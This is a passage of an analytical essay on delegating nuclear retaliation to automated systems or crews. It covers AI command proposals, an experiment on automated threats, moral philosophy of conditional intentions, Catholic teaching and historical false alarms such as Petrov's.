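Lowther and McGiffin argue for an American system mainly because of what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States, and ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They also worry about stealthy cruise missiles that fly low and take indirect routes to avoid radar. Such weapons could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order.

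They considered three ways out that did not involve an automated response:

- The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, for example by moving land-based missiles onto roads and railways. This would mean accepting many American deaths in the first strike and the possible loss of the leadership.
- It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike, a policy they called antithetical to American values.
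- It could station missiles near its adversaries so that they faced equally short warning times, and hope that shared fear would lead to arms control.

Their fourth option was a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide beforehand how to respond to various attacks. The system would then detect an attack, select among the approved responses and direct the forces. They said this differed from Perimeter, which they considered a mere "dead man" switch, because their system would assess the incoming threat itself. They conceded that artificial intelligence had failed many times and that every option carried significant risk.

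In the more detailed 2024 version, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers soon after the election and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the option closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming strike to the nearest scenario and authorise the response itself. The president might switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary so. To reduce errors, several differently designed algorithms would assess the same data, and a human would step in if they disagreed.

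Much of what is attractive in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal does not require delegation. They rightly object that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would have to learn during an attack. Rehearsal would help with that, and so would the manual mode, which leaves the decision with the president. Only the automatic mode transfers it. They maintain that their design avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority, since the president has chosen the responses in advance. But no real attack will match a rehearsed scenario exactly. When the system selects the nearest one, it determines who will die, and its classification may be wrong in ways the president never considered.

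In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) reported the political scientist Michael Horowitz's objections, including his concern about automation bias, the tendency to trust what an automated system reports. In one study, some pilots said they would want corroboration before believing an automated engine-fire warning. In a simulator, these pilots believed one without corroboration, then wrongly remembered having had it. Horowitz also noted that no country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles, so designers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated data.

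In a later article, Lowther and McGiffin partly answer the point about data. They point out that the present warning system already collects abundant data that could train an algorithm for a narrow task, such as telling a missile's infrared signature from other sources of heat. This is plausible for recognising a launch, but it does not help much with recognising a nuclear attack, which also involves judging what the launch means. If all the algorithms learn from the same incomplete history, they may also agree on a wrong answer, and the requirement for agreement would then not bring in a human.

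Horowitz's other objection was that the United States can tolerate some loss of speed because its secure second strike means it will always be able to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin correctly reply that a second strike implies that a first strike has already landed, but a launch by an American machine would not stop the incoming missiles either. A stronger reply is that the president may die before ordering the surviving submarines to fire. But a pre-delegated commander could also meet that danger, so it is not obviously a reason to let software launch within minutes. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, acknowledged that American adversaries were modernising their arsenals but still rejected an American dead hand.

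### An experiment with automated threats

If machines make nuclear threats more credible, people facing such a threat should be more likely to believe it or give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this in *Delegating Destruction* with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision, while in the other, Russia's artificial intelligence systems will launch automatically if they detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence have confirmed the arrangement.

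The first sample was 800 British citizens in September 2023, each of whom read one version. On average, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did. They were also more likely to oppose crossing Putin's red line, with 20 per cent strongly opposed, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent supported crossing it, depending on the version.

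Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 citizens in February 2024. They removed a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because its strong wording might have produced the effect. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible. The difference in their willingness to back down was in the expected direction but no longer statistically significant.

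In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read both versions in random order. Automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line, yet they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases. This is a puzzle for the theory that automated threats work better because people find them more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer as they can with a person. The members may also have thought that a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if they were facing an unprecedented machine.

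The first public sample thought that automation raised the chance of accidental nuclear use by over 13 points, and this result held in the second sample. The members of parliament saw no significant difference. At least among the public, then, some of the pressure to back down may have come from fear that the machine would malfunction. That is closer to Schelling's example of the climbers than to his example of the driver without a steering wheel.

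The evidence has limits beyond the artificial setting. The researchers told respondents that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that states are very unlikely to share the source code and have an incentive to bluff, since a successful bluff would bring the advantage without the risk of malfunction. They call the changes in attitude meaningful but modest. The scenario also concerns a threat to use nuclear weapons first during a conventional war, so it does not test whether a machine deters a decapitating strike, where the threat to retaliate is already fairly believable.

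The experiment's result is awkward for the moral case. In the scenario, Russia is the aggressor and is trying to deter others from coming to the aid of their ally Estonia, yet automation still helped the threat. Automation can make a threat more credible whether it protects a country from destruction or protects an invader's gains. An advocate of delegation therefore has to defend the particular threat as well as its effectiveness, because preventing an unprovoked nuclear attack counts in favour of a system, while preventing Estonia's rescue does not.

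A government defending its own system could reply that it would respond only to nuclear explosions on that government's territory. This rule does distinguish Perimeter from the machine in the experiment, but outsiders cannot inspect it, and the owner could change it. A government that has built the sensors, links and automatic release for defence has most of what it would need for coercion. This concern applies less to a duty crew, since officers who had agreed to avenge a destroyed country might still refuse to launch if NATO aircraft had only taken off over the Baltic.

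### How much error deterrence can pay for

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between deterrence and error. Suppose an attack kills 100 million people, retaliation kills another 100 million, and a mistaken launch leads to both. Without delegation, the yearly chance of attack is 1 in 1,000, and no retaliation follows because the attack kills everyone who could order it. Expected deaths are 0.001 × 100 million, or 100,000 a year. With delegation, the chance of attack falls to 4 in 10,000, but retaliation always follows. Expected deaths from attacks and retaliation are 0.0004 × 200 million, or 80,000 a year.

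This leaves a margin of 20,000 expected deaths. Each mistaken launch kills 200 million, so delegation lowers the total only if it adds a yearly chance of mistaken launch below 20,000 ÷ 200 million, which is 1 in 10,000. The margin depends heavily on how well the system deters:

| Yearly chance of attack with delegation | Expected yearly deaths, before mistaken launches | Yearly chance of mistaken launch at which delegation breaks even |
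|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 4 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 100,000 | Zero |

In the last row, delegation halves the chance of attack, which is impressive for any deterrent, but the system still has no margin for error. Certain retaliation doubles the deaths from each attack that still occurs, so halving the number of attacks only keeps expected deaths the same.

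A government that counted only its own citizens would find a much stronger case for delegation. Its expected losses would fall from 100,000 to 40,000 a year, because the people killed by its retaliation would be foreigners. It could accept a chance of mistaken launch of up to 6 in 10,000, six times the limit when everyone counts equally. A government may therefore sincerely believe that a system makes its people safer even though the system increases expected deaths overall.

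No one could confirm from experience that a system met the 1 in 10,000 standard. If the risk were the same every year, it would take about 30,000 years without a mistaken launch to show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk was below that level. Forty years without one, roughly Perimeter's record if it entered service in 1986, would rule out only a yearly risk above about 7 per cent. Engineers can estimate the reliability of the parts, but they cannot test the whole system in a real nuclear crisis. The benefit is just as hard to measure, because nobody can observe whether delegation has reduced the chance of attack from 10 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000.

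The time argument can widen the system's margin for error. Suppose that without delegation the leader has a 3 in 10,000 chance each year of launching on a false warning, that trust in the system reduces this to 1 in 10,000, and that a real attacker would still strike too quickly for the leader to respond. The system then prevents two mistaken launches every 10,000 years, and its own chance of error could be as high as 3 in 10,000 a year before it did more harm than good. If activating the system in a crisis doesn't make the leader more patient, the margin stays at 1 in 10,000.

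If a crew deterred as well as a machine but sometimes refused to launch, and so retaliated only 70 per cent of the time, expected deaths would fall from 80,000 to 68,000 a year, not counting those from mistaken launches. The tolerable chance of error would rise to 1.6 in 10,000. In these figures retaliation saves nobody once an attack has begun, so all its value comes from the enemy expecting it. Expected deaths would therefore be lowest, at 40,000 a year, if the enemy fully believed the threat but nobody carried it out.

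## Whether it is wrong to prepare a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out

A government could try to reach that best outcome, in which the enemy fears a retaliation that nobody would carry out, by bluffing. But spies or leaks may expose a bluff, and the surest way to look ready to retaliate is to be ready. A government that is ready in this sense has a conditional intention, which is a settled intention to do something if a stated event occurs. Four premises turn this into a moral puzzle:

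1. Once an attack has destroyed a country, retaliation against the attacker's population would kill millions of innocent people and protect nobody, so it would be wrong.
2. It is wrong to intend to do something that one knows would be wrong, even if the intention is conditional.
3. A sincere intention to retaliate may be the only thing that will prevent the attack.
4. It is right to do what will prevent a catastrophe of that size, as long as this is unlikely to cause another one.

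The first two premises imply that the government must not intend to retaliate, and the other two imply that it should. Delegation might resolve this conflict, since a leader who hands retaliation to a device or a crew might not have to intend it. Whether it does depends on why intending to retaliate would be wrong.

### Kavka's case for a wrongful intention

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do. He described a "special deterrent situation", in which a defender reasonably and correctly believes four things. First, preventing an extremely harmful and unjust offence probably requires the defender to form a conditional intention to harm innocent people. Second, this intention would very likely deter the offence. Third, the threatened harm is very large, but roughly equal to or smaller than the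 harm of the offence. Fourth, if the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

Kavka's example is a superpower that expects its rival to discover any bluff through espionage. He admitted that real cases would be rare, because bluffing is usually promising. But he noted that writers on strategy often say nuclear deterrence works only if the defending nation really means to retaliate. If they are right, the nuclear powers may be in this situation.

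Kavka rejected the second premise, which he called the wrongful intentions principle. Two examples show why people accept it. A man who plans a murder, and fails only because his victim dies of a heart attack first, seems as bad as a murderer. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult seems nearly as bad, even if the neighbour never insults him again.

Kavka replied that a deterrent intention is unlike either of these. The angry neighbour wants to kill if the insult comes, whereas the defender may have no desire to retaliate and wants the intention only for its effect on a potential attacker. If it deters the attacker, the defender never has occasion to act on it. Ordinarily, the only important results of an intention are the acts that follow from it, so it makes sense to judge the intention by the act. A deterrent intention also has what Kavka called autonomous effects,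 which occur whether or not anyone carries it out and here include preventing a nuclear attack.

His conclusion required a further assumption about when consequences should decide what a person ought to do. He proposed that when enormous harm and serious injustice are at stake, a person should do whatever has the best expected results, provided that this carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He added the proviso so that people who think it is always wrong to kill the innocent could accept the assumption, though they could still reject it if they also thought it always wrong to intend such a killing or to risk committing one deliberately.

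Kavka then argued that a good person could not do what this reasoning recommends. Someone who sees conclusive reasons against retaliating, and acts on reasons, cannot sincerely intend to retaliate. Making a private vow would only be an attempt to form that intention. A decent leader would first have to become worse, perhaps through a re-education programme that taught her to value retribution above innocent lives. By the same reasoning, a leader who is already vengeful enough to mean the threat ought not to reform.

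The philosopher Thomas Nagel called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's integrity incoherent, because a person who is justified in acting has kept her integrity. Kavka answered that someone can have good reason to start a process that later makes her a worse person, though he was uncomfortable with this result. He compared a person who refuses to corrupt herself and lets the disaster happen, one who corrupts herself, and one who tries to but is too decent to succeed. People tend to admire the last one most, although she is the only one who fails to do what she intended.

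Kavka mentioned in passing an alternative to self-corruption. A defender can pass control of the sanction to a "retaliation-agent", such as a machine programmed to respond automatically or people whom the enemy knows to be eager to punish the offence. The defender's future self could also be the agent, and Kavka thought she might have to make that self vengeful if the others were unavailable. On his account, then, delegation could spare a decent leader from having to become vengeful.

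### Gauthier on carrying out the threat, and Lewis's reply

David Gauthier, in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), questioned whether carrying out the threat would be a mistake. He was writing about rationality, meaning the effective pursuit of one's aims, not about morality. MacIntosh explains in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) that Gauthier's arguments use cases in which intending an action best serves a person's aims but performing it does not. Gauthier thought that if forming the intention was rational, acting on it was rational too, even when the act looked pointless by itself.

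Gauthier (1994) later illustrated this reasoning in *Assure and Threaten* with a puzzle of Kavka's. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The scholar is good at detecting insincerity, and what you do in the morning will not affect the payment. Kavka thought you would have no reason to drink the toxin in the morning, and so could not sincerely intend to. Gauthier replied that it would be mad not to be the sort of person who drinks it, because that person gets the million.

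Retaliation has the same structure, except that it mostly harms other people. Brams and Kilgour objected that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment guarantees the retaliation. An automatic launch device would provide that guarantee, but it would also make Gauthier's argument unnecessary, because nobody would have to find a reason to retaliate after the attack.

The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agreed with Kavka. He argued that forming an intention to retaliate and retaliating are different actions, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. A good policy may therefore require a bad act if it fails. Lewis took the same view of the people involved. If missile crews had formed the intention to retaliate because nothing else would protect the country, they would be benefactors who were also prepared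 to commit massacres, and he saw no need to reach a single verdict on them.

Gauthier eventually changed his mind about nuclear threats. Under his 1994 test, whether it is rational to keep a commitment depends on whether the person who keeps it is better off than if she had never made it. Suppose two farmers agree to help each other with the harvest. The one who is helped first is still better off after returning the help than if she had never agreed, so it is rational to return it. A failed threat is different because carrying it out normally leaves the person who made it worse off than if she had never made it.

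A general policy of making threats can sometimes pass the test. Suppose a firm's policy of starting a price war against any rival that undercuts it earns an extra £10 million a year for nine years. In the tenth year a rival ignores the threat, and the price war costs £30 million. The firm is still £60 million ahead, so Gauthier would consider it rational to go through with the price war. But what he called an apocalyptic threat would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out, and no past gains could make up for that. He concluded that a rational agent could not knowingly and sincerely make such a threat.

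### Lewis's doubt about the whole puzzle

Lewis also thought that the puzzle did not apply to actual nuclear deterrence, because no commander could know that retaliation was useless. After a large attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some were, but not how many people would survive, how many missiles the enemy still had, or whether famine and disorder would kill more than the bombs. Surrender might be the best way to save the survivors, but a counterattack might destroy unfired missiles or persuade the enemy to stop, and Lewis thought it could be the right gamble.

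On this view, the crews and the president need only intend to launch if launching would be right, and only on the right scale. Lewis believed this was enough to deter anyone. Even a strike aimed only at missiles would do terrible damage, and the enemy could not be sure that an angry survivor would stop there. If any officers intended to launch whether or not it was right, he wanted them removed from their posts at once as a danger to mankind.

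This is a good answer for a president in the first hour of a war, but it is less convincing for delegated retaliation, which happens only after the state has lost its leaders, when there may be little left to protect. Katayev's account of Perimeter also poses a problem for Lewis, because a plan to switch targets from enemy missiles to the enemy's economy gives up the most obviously useful purpose of a counterattack. Lewis did mention one purpose that such a plan might serve, depriving the enemy of the resources to dominate the post-war world. But it is doubtful that this could justify killing so many people, and Lewis himself held that an all-out retaliatory salvo "could not possibly be right".

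### Finnis, Boyle and Grisez

The firmest defence of the wrongful intentions principle comes from the lawyer John Finnis, the philosopher Joseph Boyle and the theologian Germain Grisez. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), they concluded that the West had to give up nuclear deterrence immediately, even if the Soviet Union kept its weapons. According to Hanink's review, *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*, they held that what people intend shapes who they are, so someone who intends to kill the innocent under certain conditions has already taken on the character of a murderer.

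Finnis, Boyle and Grisez compared deterrence to a bank robber who takes a hostage. The robber doesn't want to kill the hostage, and threatens to do so only to keep the guards from attacking. He expects the threat to work. Few people would say this makes his intention innocent. Kavka could object that the robber is protecting a crime while the defender is preventing one, but the three thought terrorists with noble aims could have the same kind of intention.

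They accepted that disarmament would be dangerous. They believed that only nuclear weapons could defend the West effectively, and that its democratic institutions would not last long without them. But they argued that there is not always a permissible way to fulfil a serious duty. Doctors have a duty to care for patients with kidney failure, but they may not take organs from people who need them, even if there is no other treatment.

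They also denied that anyone could settle the matter by weighing the consequences. Hanink adds that people who try reach opposite conclusions, some preferring the risk of nuclear war to Soviet rule and others the reverse. That is weak evidence against weighing consequences, since people who agree about what matters can still disagree about the risks. A stronger objection is that such different outcomes can't be compared on a common scale, but if that is true, it also undermines confident arguments that deterrence does more harm than good.

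The most important part of their case for delegation concerns bluffing. If a president has decided never to retaliate, the threat seems to involve no intention to kill. *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff* (1962), a contribution to a Catholic debate of the time, reports Anthony Kenny's view that critics had not quite refuted this defence. It adds that it is very difficult to show that Western governments have an immoral intention.

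Finnis, Boyle and Grisez answered that deterrence is a social act involving tens of thousands of people. A bluff convinces an enemy only if the missiles work and the crews train to fire them. The crews can't know that it is a bluff, because too many people would then know the secret, so they must be sincerely ready to fire on a valid order. A president who is bluffing doesn't intend to kill, but still needs thousands of other people to intend it. In *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, Grisez wrote that a secret decision never to retaliate would be to the leaders' personal moral credit, but that the public policy would still be a commitment to kill millions of innocent people.

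This argument may be wrong about what the crews intend. They may intend to obey lawful orders and trust that their superiors will give no others, much as Lewis imagined. Grisez would reply that the threat is frightening because civilians would die, so anyone who sincerely takes part in it has chosen those deaths, whatever the missiles' official targets. This seems right for the people who design the policy, but it is harder to accept for a young officer who has never seen the target list.

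Other opponents of nuclear weapons do not rely on intention. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, thinks there are strong moral arguments against deterrence but that the appeal to intention is not one of them.

### What the Catholic Church has condemned

Catholic statements on deterrence have variously addressed using nuclear weapons, threatening to use them, intending to use them, and possessing them. These differences matter for delegation because a device or a bluff might avoid one objection but not the others.

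The Second Vatican Council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities, but Grisez notes that it neither approved nor condemned the deterrent. In 1976, the American bishops went further and said it was wrong even to threaten to attack civilian populations as part of a deterrence strategy. Taken literally, that rules out even a threat that a government does not intend to carry out. Pope John Paul II nevertheless told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable". Finnis, Boyle and Grisez pointed out that he had not approved of intending to destroy cities.

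In their 1983 pastoral letter on war and peace, the American bishops rejected any intention to kill the innocent to deter nuclear war, but accepted deterrence for the time being on strict conditions. To be consistent, they needed a form of deterrence that did not depend on that intention. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought none was available. They considered threatening only military forces, but doubted that this could deter attacks on cities once a nuclear war had begun.

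Pope Francis applied the objection to possession rather than intention. *Pope Leo and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes his 2019 statement that possessing nuclear weapons is immoral, as using them is, and the National Catholic Reporter explains that this included possessing them for deterrence. Pope Leo XIV's first peace message, which Newsday (2025) covered, also criticised nuclear deterrence, as part of an irrational relationship between nations built on fear and force. In April 2026, the Holy See (2026) called reliance on deterrence "strategically and morally questionable".

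If possessing nuclear weapons is wrong, it is wrong whether a president, a crew or a machine would decide to launch them. The Vatican's announcement *World Day of Peace 2027* (2026) also quotes Pope Leo on automated decisions: "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable".

### Whether a device removes the intention

Lewis listed automatic retaliation among the ways to deter an enemy without forming a conditional intention to retaliate. He was right in one sense, because the device can retaliate without anyone intending it when the attack comes, even if the leader is dead. But somebody had to connect the device to the missiles and switch it on, and that person's intention still needs explaining.

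A landowner who sets a spring gun, which fires when an intruder touches a wire, can still be accused of intending to shoot intruders even if he is asleep when it goes off. A convincing sign and an unloaded gun might have been enough to keep people away, but by loading the gun he arranged for intruders to be shot if the warning failed. Similarly, a leader who wanted only to frighten the enemy could leave an automatic retaliation system disconnected. If she connects it because a real system is more convincing than a fake, she has chosen to deter the enemy by arranging for people to die if deterrence fails.

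Gauthier saw the same difficulty in the toxin case. He imagined a person strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in his mouth and a timed lock that will release the toxin in the morning. The person would win the million only if the scholar accepted this arrangement as evidence of an intention to drink, and not as "a dodge to avoid having any intention in the matter". A device that will certainly launch frightens an enemy whatever its owner intends, but whether the owner has formed an intention or dodged having one is the main question for anyone judging her morally. The better answer is that switching the device on is the intentional act, because the leader has then done everything that the killing requires of her, and has done it for the sake of the threat.

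Replacing the president with a machine would not answer Finnis, Boyle and Grisez's objection to nuclear deterrence. On their principles it may be worse, because a president who intends to retaliate can still have a change of heart and decide not to launch. If an automatic system is running and cannot be stopped, the president's repentance has no effect on whether it launches.

A device solves Kavka's problem about good people, because a leader can switch it on for reasons she accepts at the time. She doesn't need to become vengeful or plan an act that she will later see conclusive reasons against. But Kavka's argument allowed only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. When a leader intends to retaliate herself, that risk is the chance of an attack despite the threat, multiplied by the chance that she then retaliates. A reliable device makes retaliation certain once an attack occurs.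 If the device deterred attacks no better than a leader who had an even chance of relenting, it would double the risk of a wrongful retaliation, before counting any malfunctions.

Lewis's argument is also an objection to using a device, even though he thought a device would remove the paradox. He wanted officers removed from their posts if they were disposed to launch whether or not launching would do any good, and a device has that disposition because it launches whenever its conditions are met.

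Finnis, Boyle and Grisez argued that a bluff cannot be confined to a few people when it depends on large forces being ready to fire. This objection to deterrence is weaker against a machine than against a crew, because a handful of engineers could secretly disconnect an automated system while everyone else believed that it worked. Since outsiders cannot easily inspect such a system, a fake might deter nearly as well as a real one, without any intention to kill. The American bishops' 1976 rule would still forbid the threat. Any real country would also have ordinary missile crews, and their readiness to fire would remain a problem.

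### Whether a crew takes on what the leader avoids

Even without delegation, missile crews have a conditional intention to fire if they receive a valid order. Lewis thought they would be right to obey, partly because the order would come from someone who shared their aims and probably knew more than they did. Under pre-delegation, the crew cannot rely on a superior's judgement about the attack that has actually happened.

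The intention the officers must hold depends on how the leader drafts the delegation. Suppose the officers in a bunker have standing instructions to launch if the sensors record explosions and the line to the capital is dead. To be loyal, they must be ready to kill millions of people when those signs appear, without anyone considering whether it would serve a purpose. A leader who could not bring herself to hold that intention has arranged for them to hold it instead. People can admire the leader in Kavka's story who corrupts herself, since she gives up part of her own virtue to protect others, but a leader who protects her own virtue by corrupting a junior officer is much less admirable.

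A leader who chooses vengeful officers because she is confident they will retaliate also intends the attacker's people to die if deterrence fails, even if she tells herself that she has left the decision open. She is using the officers' characters much as she would use the settings on a machine.

Officers who are free to hold their fire can intend to launch only if it would be right, as Lewis recommended, and a decent person can hold that intention. Their leader can hope that they will refuse, while relying on the enemy's uncertainty about whether they will to deter an attack. She still knowingly creates a risk that they will commit a massacre, but she has not decided that they should. This is a moral advantage of a crew over a device, although Podvig could not establish whether the officers at Perimeter's reserve post had this freedom.

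### What a prime minister should write

The letters that British prime ministers leave for submarine commanders are an unusually clear test of these arguments. In a hypothetical case, a new prime minister can order retaliation, forbid it, or tell the commander to use his own judgement. She has told no one what she will write, and nobody will read the letter unless an attack has destroyed Britain.

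If the prime minister writes "retaliate", the intention is still hers even though the order would be carried out after her death. Someone who pays a killer to act after her own funeral still intends the murder. But the secrecy of the letter removes Kavka's reason for forming such an intention, because an enemy who cannot read it will be no more afraid of an order to retaliate than of an order to do nothing. The submarine at sea and the possibility that the letter orders retaliation are what deter the enemy, and both exist whatever she writes. Kavka's special deterrent situation arises only when a bluff would probably fail, and this bluff requires only that one person keep a secret. On his principles, then, she should forbid retaliation.

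A serious objection to this reasoning is that the enemy can follow it too. If every sensible prime minister would forbid retaliation, the enemy would know what the letter says without reading it. Deterrence would then depend on Britain sometimes electing people who would order retaliation, and a decent prime minister would be relying on the reputation of worse ones. This brings back Kavka's paradox, because the country might be better off if its leaders were known to be vengeful.

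How much this matters depends on how likely retaliation must seem to deter an enemy. A government considering the destruction of Britain would have to trust its judgment of the prime minister's conscience, and also trust the commander to obey. A moderate chance of retaliation should be enough to deter it, as with a duty crew that might refuse to launch. Lewis thought that the owners of a large arsenal could easily look frightening, and he was probably right about an attack of this kind. The prime minister can therefore forbid retaliation without giving up much deterrence, as long as she keeps that order secret.

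Under Gauthier's later test, the answer depends on whom the prime minister cares about. If she gives weight to the lives of people in the attacking country, retaliation would add an enormous loss to one that had already happened, and no earlier benefit could make up for it, so she could not rationally write the order. If she cares only about Britain, and no British people are left to suffer from fallout or a second attack, retaliation destroys nothing she values. Gauthier's objection to apocalyptic threats then does not apply to her, because she places no value on the people she would kill. His 1984 argument would have supported retaliation more readily, but even then the intention had to have some deterrent effect, and a sealed letter has hardly any.

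Lewis's view favours leaving the decision to the commander. The prime minister, writing in peacetime, cannot know whether a limited strike could still protect survivors or allies. A fixed order to destroy cities would commit the commander to a massacre even if it could achieve nothing, while a fixed order not to fire might prevent a strike that would end the war. But a submarine commander who has lost contact with home will also know very little about what a strike could achieve. Because firing would almost certainly kill people and he could only guess at the benefit, he should be instructed not to use his discretion to fire unless he has a definite reason to believe that it would save lives. Leaving the decision to him also gives the hardest part of it to someone who did not seek office to make it.

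Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would say that a prime minister does wrong by sending a nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, even if her letter to its crew forbids retaliation. They would expect her to forbid it, because they hold that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do, and Grisez would give her personal credit for doing so. But the crew would still be training to fire on a valid order, under a public policy that she directs, and the three philosophers hold that elected leaders must not support that policy in any way.

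## False alarms, and what human judgement adds

A prime minister's letter takes effect only after a real attack, but missile warning systems have several times reported attacks that were not happening. No launch followed, and opponents of automated retaliation often credit human judgement. The cases support their view, though less directly than popular accounts suggest.

### Three American alarms

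On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland detected the moon rising over Norway and reported it to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, as a massive Soviet missile attack. According to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, the stated certainty was 99.9 per cent.

Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular history, credits a senior NORAD officer, Roy Slemon, with ending the alarm. He asked the intelligence chief where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon reasoned that the Soviets would not bomb their own leader. According to a summary by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, the political scientist Nathan Orlando writes instead in the journal *Survival* that the radar station corrected its own report before NORAD had told the president. Both things may have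 happened, but one man's general knowledge ends the alarm only in the first version.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers wrongly showed a large attack. Missile crews went on alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. A technician had put a training tape into a live computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, though the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. Some officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. Radar sites reported no missiles, and after six minutes the satellites had not confirmed an attack either, so the alarm ended.

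The next serious alarm came early on 3 June 1980. Kimball (2019) writes that a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to tell him that computers showed 2,200 Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive dates this call to the 1979 alarm instead, and adds that Brzezinski was about to ring the president when the warning turned out to be false. A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the 1980 alarm (Gulf News, *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*). The fault was outside the satellites and radars, so anyone who checked them directly would have found no attack.

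Almost identical data appeared three days later, on 6 June. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, records that some bomber crews started their engines, but that officers contained the alarm without the high-level conference call they had held on 3 June. They had presumably learned to distrust the display. That distrust was useful on 6 June, but it would have been dangerous if the next warning had been real.

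### Stanislav Petrov

The best-known false alarm happened on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. In the popular account, which Orlando repeats, procedure required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to tell his superiors, who would almost certainly have ordered a launch. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he did nothing. If this account is right, his disobedience prevented a nuclear war.

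Podvig disagrees with most of this. A computer algorithm generated the alarm, which apparently travelled automatically up the whole chain to the General Staff. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but they saw no launches in the satellite images. Petrov then did report to his superiors, correctly telling the next command centre that the alarm was false.

By his own account, he had several reasons. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year, and that the Americans would not start one with so few missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Barrett's RAND study, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, attributes the alarm to reflected sunlight.

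Podvig thinks it extremely unlikely that the incident could have led to a launch. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that anyone there considered acting on this one. At most, the alarm could have led to the preliminary command, after which the leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions.

Petrov still deserves some credit. Podvig accepts that Petrov's report helped the command reach the right conclusion, and the military leadership took the incident seriously enough to investigate it at a high level. If Petrov had confirmed the attack and the leaders had sent the preliminary command, they would also have met one of the conditions for a delegated launch from a reserve post. But the Soviet habit of waiting for explosions also protected the world, and would have done so even with a worse officer on duty.

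In the 1983 incident, the operator was right when the algorithm was wrong, which is awkward for the designers of the warning system because they trusted their algorithm more than the operators.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists in northern Norway launched a large research rocket to study the upper atmosphere. A Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. According to Barrett, the rocket resembled a submarine-launched missile on radar, and a single missile worried the Russians because it might carry a weapon designed to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

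Norway had announced the launch in advance. Podvig thinks the most likely explanation is that the announcement never reached the radar operators, who were also used to seeing much smaller rockets from that site. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his portable command terminal during the incident. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed it and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the incident. Nobody claims that the leaders sent the preliminary command.

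No one in this case played the role Petrov did, and its cause was a human failure to pass on a message. People also caused other alarms. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar unit ran a training programme to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors, and the command centres received a report of missiles coming from China. The early-warning army's command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land.

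### How much a warning is worth

Even an excellent sensor gives mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose an attack comes once in 1,000 years, the sensors catch 99 per cent of attacks, and a serious false alarm comes once in ten years. Over 1,000 years, the sensors will give an average of 0.99 genuine alarms and 100 false ones. The chance that an alarm is genuine is therefore 0.99 ÷ 100.99, or about 1 in 100. An officer who dismissed every alarm without examining the evidence would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

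The usual remedy is a second kind of sensor. Sunlight on clouds may fool a satellite and the moon may fool a radar, but both are unlikely to be fooled at once. Suppose the second sensor also detects 99 per cent of attacks, and wrongly confirms only 1 in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. Then the expected number of false alarms falls from 100 to 0.1, and the chance that an alarm on both sensors is genuine rises to about 91 per cent.

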